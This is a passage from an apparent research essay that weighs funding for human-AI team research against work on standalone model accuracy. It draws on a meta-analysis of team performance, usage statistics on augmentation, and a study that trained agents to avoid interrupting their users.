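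The opposing case is that more capable models also help people more, so ordinary progress improves both standalone accuracy and team performance. In the October 2026 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers, people gained more from AI when the AI alone was stronger than the person alone (p = 0.007). Hong and colleagues expect models to take over tasks as they reach the required standard. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. People also seem to find collaborative uses without dedicated research. Kulveit and colleagues report that 52% of tasks in Anthropic's index of how people use its models are classed as augmenting the user, up from 47% in 2025.

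The meta-analysis also supports the other side. A stronger AI raises the team's score even if the person only agrees with it, and, as the first section reported, teams on average did worse than their better member. Teams did better relative to both the person alone and the better member when the person and AI handled different parts of the work. These comparisons were exploratory, and the experiments differed in many other ways, so they don't establish that dividing the work caused the gains.

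The capacity trade-off shrinks as models improve, so it is a poor reason to move research money towards teams. A better reason is that models haven't acquired some useful habits as they have become more capable. In the study that penalised agents for interrupting their users, a much smaller trained agent followed users' preferences far better than GPT-5 did, and lost almost no task performance through the training. For that kind of skill, research on teams and research on standalone accuracy need only compete for researchers' time, not for model capacity.
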